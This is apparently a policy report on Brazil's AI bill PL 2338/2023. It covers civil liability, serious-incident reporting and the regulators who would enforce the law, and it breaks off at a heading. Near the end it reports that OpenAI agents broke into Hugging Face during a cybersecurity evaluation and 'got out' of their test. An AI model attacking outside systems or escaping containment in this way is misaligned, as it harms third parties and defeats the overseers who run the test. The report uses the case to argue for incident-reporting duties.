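# Civil liability, serious-incident reporting and sanctions in Eduardo Gomes's AI bill for Brazil (PL 2338/2023)

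## The bill, its successive drafts and the authorities that would enforce it

PL 2338/2023 would be Brazil's first general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by risk, gives rights to the people they affect, and puts duties on the companies and public bodies that build or use them. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, received it in March 2025 and had not voted on it by late November 2026, so it is not yet law.

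Senator Eduardo Gomes, of the Liberal Party in the state of Tocantins, was the bill's rapporteur (*relator*), first in the Senate's temporary committee on AI and then on the Senate floor. A rapporteur studies a bill, recommends which amendments to accept, and advises the house to pass or reject the result. He may also propose a substitute (*substitutivo*), a full replacement text. When the house adopts a substitute, it discards the original wording and any rival bills it was considering alongside it. The current text is therefore largely Gomes's, although another senator introduced the bill, which still carries that senator's name and its original number.

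### From the jurists' draft to the Senate's vote

In 2022 the Senate appointed a commission of jurists to combine three earlier AI bills into one. The commission delivered the first version that December, and Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it as PL 2338 in May 2023 (the "2023 bill").

Gomes published a preliminary substitute for comment on 24 April 2024 (the "April 2024 draft"). In June he submitted his first substitute with a formal report (the "June 2024 substitute"), and on 4 July he read a revised version to the committee (the "July 2024 revision"). He had by then accepted 21 amendments in full and 20 in part, according to the official procedural record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The committee was due to vote on 9 July, but that day Senator Marcos Rogério filed requests to postpone both the debate and the vote, and the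 committee put the bill off.

Gomes read out a new text more than four months later. In the meantime, the committee held a hearing on 4 September about self-regulation and good practice. The hearing's five-member panel included a Washington trade association for technology companies and Brazil's National Confederation of Industry, but no consumer organisation.

In the version that Gomes read on 28 November, he accepted 26 amendments in full and 29 in part. By 5 December he had accepted 27 in full and nearly sixty in part, including some that he had rejected outright a week earlier. These counts are a crude measure because they treat minor and major changes equally, but they give some idea of how much he was still conceding at the end. One of the last amendments he accepted came from Marcos Rogério, the senator who had asked for the delay in July. Gomes rejected it on 3 December and accepted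 it in full on 5 December. The best-known concession of those weeks removed social network algorithms from the list of high-risk systems, as opposition senators had demanded.

The committee approved the substitute on 5 December, and the full Senate agreed the same day to treat it as urgent. Senators filed 45 more floor amendments. The author of 14 withdrew them, and Gomes advised rejecting the other 31. The leaders of three parties, including the left-wing Workers' Party and Gomes's own Liberal Party, had each asked for a separate vote on one amendment, but none of these requests remained when the Senate decided on the bill.

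On 10 December the Senate approved the substitute by symbolic vote, which has no roll call but lets opponents have their dissent noted. Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta did so. Senators made only one change on the floor, a drafting adjustment to article 44. The second reading followed immediately, and the text passed it without another vote because nobody offered amendments. This is the "Senate text", which went to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

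The requests for separate votes were withdrawn, so senators voted on the bill as a package and never on individual rules about liability, incident reporting or fines. The near-unanimous result is therefore good evidence that they found the compromise acceptable as a whole, but rather weak evidence of what they thought of any particular part.

### Whom the bill covers, and how it sorts systems

The bill's duties fall on people and organisations it calls *agentes de inteligência artificial*. This report uses "regulated agent" for the term because "AI agent" in English now usually means software that acts on its own. The 2023 bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), had two kinds of regulated agent. A supplier develops or commissions a system in order to market it or build it into a service under its own name, whether or not it charges. An operator uses a system in its own name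 or for its own benefit, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A company that makes a diagnostic program is a supplier, a hospital that runs the program is an operator, and someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is neither. The Senate text instead covers developers, distributors and deployers, so it also includes firms that pass a system along the chain without having built it.

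Above ordinary systems the bill sets two tiers. Excessive-risk systems are those it bans. In the 2023 bill there were three:

- systems that use subliminal techniques to lead people into harmful or dangerous behaviour;
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups, such as children or disabled people, to the same end;
- scoring of citizens by the state, where the score decides access to goods, services or public policies in an illegitimate or disproportionate way.

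The police could use continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation. They could use it only to pursue crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, to look for victims or missing people, or to deal with a crime in progress.

High-risk systems are lawful but carry extra duties. Pacheco's list had fourteen purposes, among them hiring and managing workers, credit scoring, access to essential services, medical uses, self-driving vehicles that could injure people, the courts and border control. The enforcing authority could add to the list on any one of several grounds, such as that a system operated on a large scale, that its harms would be hard to reverse, or that a similar system had already done damage. Before adding a purpose, the authority had to consult the relevant sector's regulator, hold a public consultation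 and a hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact.

Under Pacheco's 2023 bill, the supplier assigned its own system to a risk tier in a preliminary assessment before the system went on the market. A high-risk label brings more work and more legal exposure, so suppliers have a reason to understate the risk. To counter this, the bill required the supplier to keep a record of the assessment even when it concluded that the risk was not high, let the authority reclassify the system, and allowed penalties for fraudulent, incomplete or untrue assessments. The powers to reclassify and penalize are useful only if the authority has the staff and information to check the supplier's assessment.

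The duties in the upper tiers add to rights that the 2023 bill gave everyone affected by an AI system. A person could ask why a system had reached a decision about them and expect an answer within fifteen days, extendable once. They could contest decisions with significant effects and request human review. A human had to make the final decision where the outcome might endanger life or physical integrity, or would be hard to reverse. People could pursue these rights before administrative bodies or in court, alone or collectively, so enforcement was divided from the start between regulators, who supervise and punish, and judges, who hear claims from those harmed.

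### Three terms from the law of liability

To win damages in a Brazilian court, a victim ordinarily has to prove harm, fault (intent or carelessness), and a causal link between the harm and the defendant's conduct. Fault is often hard to prove when the conduct is the design or use of a complicated program, because the defendant holds the evidence.

Under *strict liability*, the person claiming compensation does not have to prove fault. If a bank's scoring system causes a customer a wrongful loss, the bank pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The customer must still prove the loss and that the system caused it.

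Under *presumed fault*, liability still depends on fault, but the court assumes the bank was at fault unless the bank shows that it was careful, so the bank loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

*Reversal of the burden of proof* is a wider device that makes the defendant, rather than the victim, prove a disputed fact. That fact could be fault, whether the system malfunctioned, or whether the malfunction caused the loss. A victim may need a reversal even under strict liability, because causation can be as hard to establish as carelessness when nobody outside the company can inspect the system. Gomes's substitutes rewrote the 2023 bill's liability rules, and the dispute over those changes used these three terms.

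### The authorities

Pacheco's bill did not name the authority that would enforce it. It defined the "competent authority" as a body of the federal administration responsible for implementing the law and checking compliance throughout the country, and left the executive to choose which body that would be. Sector regulators had a minor role, including the right to be consulted before the authority changed the risk lists.

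The texts that Gomes steered through the Senate in 2024 replaced this with a network of bodies. The Senate text creates a national system of AI regulation and governance (SIA) and makes the ANPD its coordinator. The ANPD is the data protection authority that already enforces Brazil's general data protection law (LGPD). The system also includes the existing sector regulators, a standing council in which the regulators cooperate, and a committee of experts and scientists.

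The bill divides powers roughly by market. A regulator that already oversees an industry makes the detailed AI rules for it, supervises compliance and imposes penalties. The Central Bank would probably supervise a bank's credit model, for example, and the health surveillance agency Anvisa would probably supervise diagnostic software in a medical device. The ANPD sets general rules, coordinates the other regulators and represents Brazil abroad on AI. It also has full powers to regulate and penalize in any economic activity that has no regulator of its own. This could cover a large share of AI use, including high-risk uses such as recruitment software, which has no dedicated sector agency.

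This design is defensible because sector regulators already know their industries and have inspectors, while a single new AI agency would have needed years to acquire either. Naming the ANPD in the law also avoids waiting for the executive to pick an authority. The drawback is that responsibilities overlap. If a hospital's triage system mishandled patient records, the case could concern both the health regulator and the ANPD, the latter in two capacities, and much would depend on how well the cooperation council settles such cases. Agencies with different budgets and habits may also enforce the same duty very unevenly. The system's members would receive the reports of serious incidents and impose the fines, so its design affects all the rules that follow.

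### In the Chamber of Deputies

Under article 65 of the Constitution, the second house reviews a bill passed by the first and sends it back if it amends the text. If the Chamber changes Gomes's text, the Senate must vote again before the president can sign or veto the bill.

This helps to explain why the Chamber delayed its vote in June 2026. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had wanted the special committee on AI to vote by 9 June and the full house by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he dropped this timetable. The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressistas party, had not finished his report, according to O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026), and Motta wanted talks with the Senate before going further, as Lins reported in *Motta adia votação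 da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The bill had also grown, with 37 other proposals attached to it on 1 October, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

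At a business conference on 11 November, which Borges covered in *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026), Ribeiro argued that ordinary legislation cannot keep pace with the technology and called for flexible governance that allows frequent updates. He also said that companies are struggling to control their own systems and that industry leaders fear a loss of control. These remarks do not show what he would do with Gomes's enforcement rules. The flexibility he described could mean leaving more of the detail to the regulators, which would make the SIA more important, or it could mean fewer fixed obligations.

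His critics expect the second. Humberto Ribeiro, director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, told the news site ICL Notícias that the deputy was working to hollow out AI regulation (Prado, 2026, *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*). The accusation is based on the deputy's work on other bills. He also handled a bill of tax breaks for data centres and, by the site's account, worked to weaken a competition bill aimed at large technology platforms. This record gives reason to suspect his sympathies, but it does not show which clauses he would cut.

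Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026) reported on 19 November that President Lula's government had made the bill one of its priorities for the end of the year and that it still awaited a Chamber vote. On 3 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting to clear pending business and pass the 2027 budget, as Grandi reported in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (2026). The Chamber's standing rules archive most unfinished bills when a legislature ends, but they exempt bills from the Senate, so this one would remain pending if it missed that window.

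Even if the bill passed quickly, its general provisions would not apply until 730 days after official publication under the Senate text. Some parts, including the banned uses and the rules on generative systems, would take effect after 180 days. If the law were published in early 2027 on those terms, its general provisions would start to apply in early 2029.

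## Who pays for harm, and what the victim must prove

Articles 27 to 29 of the 2023 bill, as published by the Senado Federal, dealt with compensation. A supplier or operator whose system caused harm had to compensate for it in full, however autonomous the system was, so a company could not avoid liability by arguing that the software had decided on its own. The duty covered financial loss, *dano moral* (injury to dignity, reputation or peace of mind) and harm to groups.

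What the victim had to prove depended on the system's risk tier. Suppliers and operators were strictly liable for harm caused by high-risk systems, and by excessive-risk systems they ran despite the ban. For all other systems, the court would presume fault and reverse the burden of proof in the victim's favour.

Under Article 28, defendants could avoid liability by proving that they had not put the system into circulation, used it or profited from it. They could also avoid it by proving that the harm came entirely from the victim, a third party or an external fortuitous event, meaning an accident unconnected with the risks of the defendant's own business. A model failure that the maker could not have foreseen would probably not count as external, since such failures are a risk of selling models.

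The bill did not make clear whether strictly liable defendants were jointly liable or each owed only a share of the damages. Its requirement of full repair suggested joint liability, but it also said that they would answer "in proportion to" their participation in the harm. Suppose a victim loses R$20,000, and a court attributes 60% of the harm to the software supplier and 40% to the company that used the software. If each owes only its share, the victim must pursue both, and cannot recover R$12,000 if the supplier is insolvent. Under joint liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from either company, and the two then divide the cost between themselves.

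The bill also expressly reversed the burden of proof only for victims of ordinary systems. Someone harmed by a high-risk system still had to prove causation. A judge could probably have reversed the burden in those cases under general procedural law, but the omission was odd because high-risk systems can do the most harm.

### Gomes's return to the general codes

Article 32 of the April 2024 draft kept the division between strict liability and presumed fault, as comments the consumer institute Idec (2024) sent to Gomes on 8 May show. But the draft left credit scoring off the high-risk list, so scoring systems would have come under the weaker rule, presumed fault. Bank customers could still have relied on consumer law.

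In June Gomes restored credit scoring to the list and abandoned the two-tier rule. Under the June 2024 substitute, consumer cases would follow the Consumer Defense Code, and all other cases the Civil Code and special laws. Judges would choose the liability standard case by case, considering:

- the system's autonomy and degree of risk;
- the nature of the parties, and whether a law already gave them their own liability regime;
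- the impact on the people affected, especially any violation of fundamental rights.

The substitute also required judges to consider the high-risk classification when applying article 927, sole paragraph, of the Civil Code. This clause imposes strict liability where a statute provides for it, or where the defendant's normal activity by its nature creates a risk to other people's rights. Courts decide which activities qualify. The June wording would have given victims a strong argument for strict liability, but it would not have brought every high-risk AI system under the clause.

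Gomes (2024) explained the change in two sentences in *Parecer*, the formal report that accompanied the substitute. He wrote that much of AI was already a settled part of daily life and that experience had shown the two codes to be adequate. His earlier examples of such AI included character recognition, spelling correction, antivirus programs and video games. But the 2023 bill had reserved strict liability for high-risk systems, and in the same report Gomes names school admissions and access to public benefits as uses that need greater care. Experience with spelling correction is weak evidence that the codes can handle those uses. His reason supports leaving ordinary systems to the general law more than it supports dropping the stricter rule for high-risk ones.

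Senator Styvenson Valentim proposed an amendment that would have allowed AI only to assist human decisions and made a system's supervisor pay for any harm the system caused. Gomes rejected it because many systems work without human supervision, some of them faster than a human could react.

Articles 35 to 39 of the Senate text contain the liability rules. *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (Mulholland, 2026) quotes the main ones. Caitlin Mulholland, a professor of civil law at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, is among the sharpest critics of the liability chapter. Consumer cases still fall under the Consumer Defense Code, and other cases under the Civil Code and special laws. Judges still weigh autonomy, risk and the nature of the parties. The Senate text no longer includes impact as a separate criterion or the instruction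 about article 927.

The rule on proof changed in the victim's favour. Under the June text, the judge was to reverse the burden of proof "at his discretion" if the victim showed that they could not produce the evidence, or if the way the system worked made causation too onerous to prove. The Senate text drops the reference to discretion, so a judge who finds that either condition is met must reverse the burden. It also extends the second condition from causation to all the requirements of civil liability, including fault. Between June and December, victims outside consumer law lost some support for a claim of strict liability but gained a firmer right to have the burden of proof reversed.

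Companies that test systems in a regulatory sandbox, under an authority's supervision, remain liable for harm to third parties. Both the June 2024 substitute and article 38 of the Senate text provide for this, and Mulholland approves because it prevents companies from using innovation to escape responsibility. Article 39 preserves the liability rules in special laws, such as those on medical and environmental harm. The June substitute exempted research and testing that stayed off the market from the entire AI law, though consumer, data protection and environmental law still applied. Because the substitute left compensation to existing law, a victim of exempt research or testing would mainly have lost the benefit of the new rule on proof.

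### What consumer law already provides

Article 12 of the Consumer Defense Code makes manufacturers, producers, builders and importers liable without fault for harm from defective products, including defects of design and inadequate information about risks. Article 14 applies the same rule to service providers. A product or service is defective if it lacks the safety a consumer can expect. Companies along the supply chain are jointly liable, and Idec counts the developers of software and algorithms as part of that chain.

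Article 6, VIII, lets a judge reverse the burden of proof when the consumer's claim is plausible or the consumer is badly placed to prove it. The supplier can still avoid liability by proving that there was no defect, or that the consumer or a third party was solely to blame. The 2023 bill did not list the absence of a defect as a defence, so it was stricter than consumer law in this respect for high-risk systems.

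### A refused loan and a rejected job application

Suppose a bank's scoring system confuses a customer with a debtor of the same name, so the bank refuses her a mortgage and she loses a R$20,000 deposit on a flat. Under the 2023 bill, credit rating was a high-risk use, so the bank and the software's supplier would both have been strictly liable. She would have had to prove that she lost the deposit and that the mistaken score led to the refusal. She could also have relied on the Consumer Defense Code, which the bill left in force.

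Under the Senate text she relies on the code directly, and little changes. The bank cannot defend itself by showing that it chose its software carefully. She can claim the whole R$20,000 from the bank without proving how much of the error was the supplier's, and the judge can make the bank explain what its system did. The case would be harder for a customer whose data were accurate but whose score turned out to be a poor prediction, because the bank could argue that the service was not defective. Even under the 2023 bill, that customer would have had to persuade the court that the refusal was wrongful.

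If she lost no money, she would have to claim for non-financial harm (*dano moral*). Brazilian courts sometimes presume such harm from the wrong itself (*dano in re ipsa*), so the claimant need not prove it. *A Ruina Estrutural da Responsabilidade Civil no PL 04* (Froes, 2026) criticises the repeated use of this presumption as disguised punishment, because it can lead to an award without any concrete loss. If a court applied it to a wrongful refusal of credit, the customer would have one less thing to prove.

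A company's screening program might reject a job applicant because of an employment gap that was maternity leave. She is not the company's consumer. The 2023 bill classed recruitment as high-risk, so the employer and the program's supplier would have been strictly liable. She would have had to show that the program screened her out unlawfully and that this harmed her. The harm would have been hard to prove because she might not have got the job anyway, so she would probably have claimed for a lost chance or for *dano moral*.

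Under the Senate text, the Civil Code and any applicable special law govern her claim. She can argue that automated screening is a hazardous activity under article 927, citing the program's autonomy and risk tier. If the judge agrees, her legal position is roughly the same as it would have been under the 2023 bill.

If the judge disagrees, liability depends on fault. But the applicant has no access to the model or its records, so she has a good case for reversing the burden of proof. The employer would then have to show that it was careful or that the program did not cause the rejection. This comes close to the presumed fault that the 2023 bill reserved for ordinary systems. An employer that could document proper testing for bias might therefore win under the Senate text and lose under the 2023 bill. The applicant would also have to sue without knowing which standard the judge would apply.

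She would have some help even without an AI law. Article 42 of the LGPD allows a judge to reverse the burden of proof for people harmed by unlawful processing of their personal data, and the program processed hers. But the LGPD leaves that decision to the judge, whereas the Senate text says the judge *will* reverse the burden.

### The case for stricter rules

Idec wanted strict and joint liability for every AI system, regardless of its risk tier or whether the victim was a consumer. It argued that people outside the supply chain know far too little about these systems to find the defect, identify who was careless and prove it. It also argued that fault-based liability weakens companies' incentive to monitor quality, and so encourages a market in unsafe products. In its view, article 927 already covers AI as a risky activity.

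Idec considered reversing the burden of proof insufficient. This seems overstated, because once the burden has shifted, the defendant loses if nobody can explain the failure. The incentive argument is harder to answer, since a company liable only for carelessness has less reason to look for precautions beyond those a court would expect. But strict liability for everything would cover some unlikely defendants. Idec's proposed wording applied to operators as well as suppliers, so a small shop that used a translation program with reasonable care could have owed full compensation for a harmful mistranslation, and would then have had to recover the money from a developer that might be abroad.

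Idec's constitutional objection was stronger. Article 37, § 6, of the Constitution makes public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, strictly liable for the harm they cause. The April 2024 draft applied presumed fault to ordinary systems without excepting the state, so a welfare agency could in principle have avoided paying by proving it had been careful. Idec called this flagrantly unconstitutional. The June text largely removed the problem, because it no longer prescribed presumed fault and it directed judges to consider whether a party was already subject to its own liability regime. If our job applicant had applied to a public agency, she could rely on the Constitution directly.

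Mulholland objects to the June change itself, arguing that sending victims back to the general codes states the obvious and leaves the difficult problems to judges. The hardest is causation. A generative system samples its output from a probability distribution, so there may be no fixed chain of events for a court to reconstruct. She cites the suit a teenager's parents filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide over months of conversation. A court in such a case has to decide how far a chatbot's answers can count as the cause of another person's act.

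She suggests that courts could presume causation. The victim would prove the harm and show that the defendant had created a risk of which that harm was a typical result, and the court could then infer causation from probabilities. This would help when a person suffers an injury that is rare without the system. It would help the job applicant less, because rejection is a typical result of all screening, lawful or not, and the applicant would still need evidence that her rejection was wrongful.

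Mulholland and Idec disagree on how several defendants should share liability. Mulholland credits the 2023 bill's proportional formula with recognising that developers, model trainers, operators and others may each contribute to a harm. Idec wanted to delete the formula and make the defendants jointly liable. Proportional shares are fairer to minor contributors, but they leave the victim to work out how much each party in the supply chain contributed, which an outsider is poorly placed to do.

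Mulholland also values the 2023 bill for its effect on conduct before any harm occurs. Strict liability for high-risk systems gave companies a financial reason to assess risks, document decisions and take precautions. The Senate text weakens that incentive, but she goes too far when she writes that it abandons the demand for continuous assessment. The June 2024 substitute had already separated liability from the risk tiers while still requiring impact assessments of high-risk systems throughout their life. Linking liability to the tiers also had a drawback, because it gave suppliers one more reason to understate the risk.

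Mulholland suspects that the change served economic interests, and invokes the theory of regulatory capture, in which rules come to favour the industry they are meant to control. Companies plausibly gain from the change, but her evidence is the content of the rule, which cannot show why Gomes adopted it. In the same report, he rejected an amendment that would have taken credit assessment off the high-risk list, which fits poorly with a simple account of capture.

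### The case for existing law

The best defence of Gomes's choice is that general rules can handle new facts. Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, whom Mulholland quotes, argue that new problems do not necessarily need new legal solutions, because judges can usually find an answer in the values of the existing legal order. They accept that legislation is sometimes indispensable. Even Idec wrote that Brazilian law still offered adequate answers on liability. It disagrees with Gomes mostly about whether existing law already requires strict liability for all AI or lets judges decide which uses are hazardous.

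A separate regime would also have created disputes over which rules applied. Two applicants could suffer the same discrimination, one from a manager and the other from a program, and have to prove different things. Lawyers would then argue over whether the manager or the program had really made the decision. In its opinion on the July 2024 revision, the lawyers' institute IAB warned that rules based on technological standards quickly become obsolete and recommended regulating uses through general principles. The institute was discussing AI law as a whole, but its point has some force for liability, since the Civil Code applies whatever technology a system uses.

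A professional voice-over artist claimed that an advertising campaign had used his voice without permission. The first judge dismissed the claim because the voice had come from a commercial AI tool, Microsoft Azure. In October 2024 the São Paulo Court of Justice annulled that judgment and ordered an expert comparison of the voices, holding that using such a tool did not by itself remove the user's duty of care. Mulholland sees this as confirmation that judges are improvising where legislation is missing. It is at least as good an example of a court rejecting a bad defence under general law. But the claimant won only a further round of evidence, and he would have great difficulty proving that recordings of his voice had helped to train the model. The Senate text's rule on proof was written to address this kind of difficulty.

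The Senate text's greatest weakness is unpredictability. Mulholland fears that judges will reach scattered and contradictory decisions, and she notes that the text does not define how opaque a system must be before the burden shifts. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, complained in its study of the Senate text that the lack of a specific AI law creates legal uncertainty. A law that left courts to settle the liability standard case by case would preserve much of that uncertainty for everyone outside consumer law. The June instruction on article 927 would have reduced that uncertainty with few drawbacks, and restoring it would be a smaller change than returning to the 2023 bill.

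### The Chamber and the Civil Code reform

Articles 35 to 39 were still the text before the Chamber when Mulholland's article appeared in May 2026. The Chamber could still amend them.

The rules could also change without any amendment to the AI bill. PL 4/2025 would reform the Civil Code, and minutes published by Senado Federal show that the Senate committee examining it has held hearings on civil liability. The AI bill refers to the Civil Code instead of setting its own standard, so a new version of article 927 would normally apply to AI cases too. If the reform required courts to consider official risk classifications, it would restore much of the link that the Senate dropped after June 2024. A narrower hazard clause would leave more victims relying on fault and on the reversed burden of proof.

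Changes to the definition of harm would also matter, particularly to people like the job applicant who have suffered an indignity but can show little financial loss. Froes, whose title calls the reform the structural ruin of civil liability, thinks courts award damages too readily without proof of loss. If Congress agreed and tightened that requirement, the applicant could win on fault and causation and still receive nothing.

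## The duty to report serious incidents

People sue for compensation after the harm, and the judgment normally binds only the parties. Regulators who receive a prompt report of a dangerous failure can limit the damage while it is still happening and may be able to warn others who use the same system.

Article 31 of the 2023 bill, as published by the Senado Federal, gave this duty to every regulated agent, supplier and operator alike, whatever the system's risk tier. They had to tell the competent authority about "serious security incidents". The Portuguese word *segurança* means both safety and security, and the article's examples go well beyond hacking:

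- danger to people's lives or physical integrity;
- interruption of critical infrastructure;
- serious damage to property or the environment;
- serious violations of fundamental rights.

The list is open-ended. A risk to life is enough, so a near miss counts, but property or the environment must suffer serious damage. The bill does not define an incident or explain what makes one serious. If a recruitment program unlawfully rejected an applicant because of her maternity leave, it probably violated a fundamental right, but the employer could not tell from article 31 whether a single rejection was serious enough to report.

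Companies had to report within a "reasonable" time, which the authority would define. The authority would then check how serious the incident was and could order the company to reverse or mitigate its effects. It could do this without finding that the company had broken the law, so it could also respond to failures that were nobody's fault.

### What changed in June 2024

In article 38 of the June 2024 substitute, Gomes (2024) kept the four categories and added harm to the integrity of information, harm to the democratic process, and the spread of disinformation and of speech that promotes hatred or violence. The drafting is poor, since the last addition, read literally, covers serious violations *of* the spread of disinformation. The intention is clear enough, but the scope is uncertain. The substitute defines informational integrity as a quality of information that is predominantly accurate,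 consistent and reliable as a whole, so one false answer from a chatbot would probably not count as harm to it, while a video generator that flooded an election with fabricated speeches might. Many cases fall between these two, and a cautious company might restrict lawful political content to avoid having anything to report.

Article 77 of the Senate text leaves AI systems that affect freedom of expression, such as those that moderate online content, to separate legislation, according to a 2026 technical note by CGI.br, the multi-sector committee that helps govern Brazil's internet. The committee wants the Chamber to delete the article. If it stays, any duty to report harm to public information would probably fall mainly on the makers of generative tools, and much less on the platforms where the generated material spreads.

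Gomes's other change made reporting due only after the competent authority had set both the deadline and the criteria for judging severity. Under the 2023 wording, a victim or prosecutor could have argued that a company owed a report within a reasonable time even if the authority had not yet defined one. The June wording rules out that argument, and article 38 sets no date by which the authority must act.

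The condition is defensible because, without it, companies would have to guess which incidents count as serious and risk a penalty for guessing wrong, and many would report trivial faults to protect themselves. But it also suspends the duty for clearly serious incidents, such as a death, until the authority issues its rules. The Chamber could avoid this by writing into the law a default deadline for reporting the most serious cases, which would apply until then.

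The June substitute also made it less clear who should receive a report. Companies would report to the "relevant authorities", but the coordinating authority would verify the severity and issue any order. Because sector regulators would supervise their own markets, one body might receive the report and another respond to it. Article 41 required the coordinator to write the reporting procedures with the rest of the SIA, and those procedures would have to specify who receives reports.

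Article 18 separately required those responsible for high-risk systems to set up internal procedures for reporting incidents and malfunctions, so companies would have had a process in place before their first report was due. Sector regulators could relax this requirement.

Incident reporting remains in the Senate text, and FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta* covers it alongside supervision and penalties. The conditional start most deserves the Chamber's attention because it determines whether companies have to report any incidents in the law's first years.

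### Risks discovered after release

The 2023 bill's rules on impact assessments contained a second duty, in article 24, § 5. If a regulated agent learned of an unexpected risk to people's rights after releasing a system or putting it into use, it had to inform the authorities and the people affected "immediately". Article 27, § 4, of the June substitute kept this duty and extended it from risks to impacts, but required them to be "relevant" as well as unexpected.

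This duty is in some ways stronger than the one to report incidents. It applies before anything has gone badly wrong, requires companies to inform the people at risk as well as the regulators, and does not depend on the authority setting a deadline. Its weakness is the word "unexpected". A company that listed a failure in its impact assessment could argue that it had expected the risk and so had nothing to report when the failure occurred. Companies would then have a reason to list every conceivable risk. The authority could reply that a listed failure was still unexpected if it turned out to be far more frequent or harmful than the company had predicted.

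Article 26 of the Senate text, quoted in *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (Batista, 2025), requires companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems before release and throughout their life. This should help companies discover new risks, but regulators, patients, customers and workers benefit only if companies also have to pass on what they find. The final law should therefore state the duty to warn expressly rather than leave it to be inferred from the duty to assess.

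The Senate text also makes unexpected risks harder to identify, because article 12 says a company "may" carry out a preliminary assessment of its system's risk tier, whereas the 2023 bill required one. A company that never made the assessment might not realise that its system was high-risk, and might have no record of the risks it originally expected. CGI.br calls it contradictory to base a law on risk and then make the risk analysis optional, and proposes changing "may" to "must".

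### How the deadline compares

Brazil has left a reporting deadline to the regulator before. Article 48 of the LGPD requires organisations to report data breaches within a reasonable time, as defined by the ANPD. The law took effect in September 2020, but the ANPD did not issue a binding deadline until April 2024. Until then, it recommended reporting within two working days. Resolution 15/2024 gives the organisation in charge of the data three working days to inform both the ANPD and the people concerned, starting when it learns that an incident has affected personal data. The organisation can add missing details later.

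The delay lasted more than three and a half years, but the duty to report breaches existed throughout. Under the June substitute's condition, there would have been no duty to report AI incidents during a similar delay. The authority would have 730 days to prepare before the Senate text's general provisions take effect, though judging by the LGPD's record, this might not be enough.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets reporting deadlines in the law itself. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident once they establish that the system caused it, or probably did. They must report no later than fifteen days after becoming aware of the incident, or ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it afterwards.

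The European rule is clearer about timing but covers fewer systems, since article 73 applies only to the high-risk tier. Brazil's duty has no such limit in either the 2023 or the June 2024 version. This helps when a supplier has wrongly placed a dangerous system in a lower tier, because the incident may be the first sign of the mistake.

### A hospital triage system

Suppose a hospital uses software to rank emergency patients by urgency. After an update, the software starts giving low priority to diabetic patients whose heart attacks cause little chest pain. A nurse notices that one of them has waited three hours and raises the alarm. The hospital checks the system's automatic records and finds forty similar rankings over two weeks, though nobody has died.

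Under the June 2024 wording, the case would unfold roughly as follows.

1. The hospital decides whether the failure is reportable. A risk to life is enough, so the absence of a death does not matter, and neither does the system's risk tier. Whether the risk was *serious* would depend on the authority's criteria, but forty delayed heart patients would be hard to exclude.

2. Both the hospital and the software's developer owe a report, as does any distributor, because the duty covers all regulated agents. The hospital knows what happened to its patients, while the developer knows what the update changed and which other hospitals installed it. The text does not tell them whether a joint report would be sufficient, or whether the developer's time starts to run when the hospital finds the problem or when the developer hears of it.

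3. They identify the authority. FIEMG expects health applications to come under Anvisa and ANS, the agency for private health insurance. The coordinating authority would still have to verify the severity under article 38.

4. They report within the deadline that the authority has set. If it has set none, the incident duty does not yet apply. The hospital and developer should still rely on the rule about unexpected risks, and immediately warn the authorities and the patients whom the software ranked too low.

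5. The authority checks the severity and decides what to order. It could tell the developer to withdraw the update and alert other hospitals, and tell this hospital to return to manual triage and re-examine patients it had sent home. Article 38 does not mention switching a system off, but a temporary halt would be a natural way to mitigate the effects. The authority could also order an independent audit.

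The authority should also examine the developer's impact assessment. The June substitute required companies to revise the assessment at least whenever they significantly altered a high-risk system. If the developer had treated this system update as routine, the authority would want to know why.

The process depends heavily on the hospital's willingness to report, even though its report could help patients sue it for compensation. The bill encourages reporting by penalising breaches, and the June text counts cooperation and prompt correction in a company's favour when the authority sets the penalty. It also lets the authority receive anonymous complaints, so the nurse could report the problem if the hospital did not.

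### Incidents during testing and research

The 2023 bill had no general exemption for research. The June substitute exempted testing and research from the whole law, including the duty to report incidents, as long as the purpose remained exclusively scientific investigation and development.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August 2026 investigation by the evaluation group METR. Would a company have to report a similar incident in Brazil?

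On the most natural reading of the June text, the company would have a strong argument that it did not have to report, because an evaluation is a form of testing. The best reply relies on the proviso. A company testing a model it intends to sell also has a commercial purpose, so its purpose is arguably not *exclusively* scientific. An authority could add that agents attacking another company's live systems have gone beyond the test. Both arguments are plausible, but a company that wanted to stay silent could reasonably expect a long dispute. If the evaluation took place abroad and affected nobody in Brazil, the law would probably not apply anyway.

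Other laws would fill only part of the gap. A breach of personal data, for example, could still require a report to the ANPD, but that report would ordinarily come from the organisation whose data the agents had reached, which might know little about them. The company running the test would not necessarily have to explain how the agents got out.

The EU's AI Act also excludes testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Even so, the Act might not cover an accidental escape, since the company had planned to keep the test contained. A better exception for Brazil would keep research outside the law's ordinary duties but require the developer to report any serious incident that affected outsiders. This would add little work for researchers, because most experiments never cause such incidents.

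### How much to define in the law

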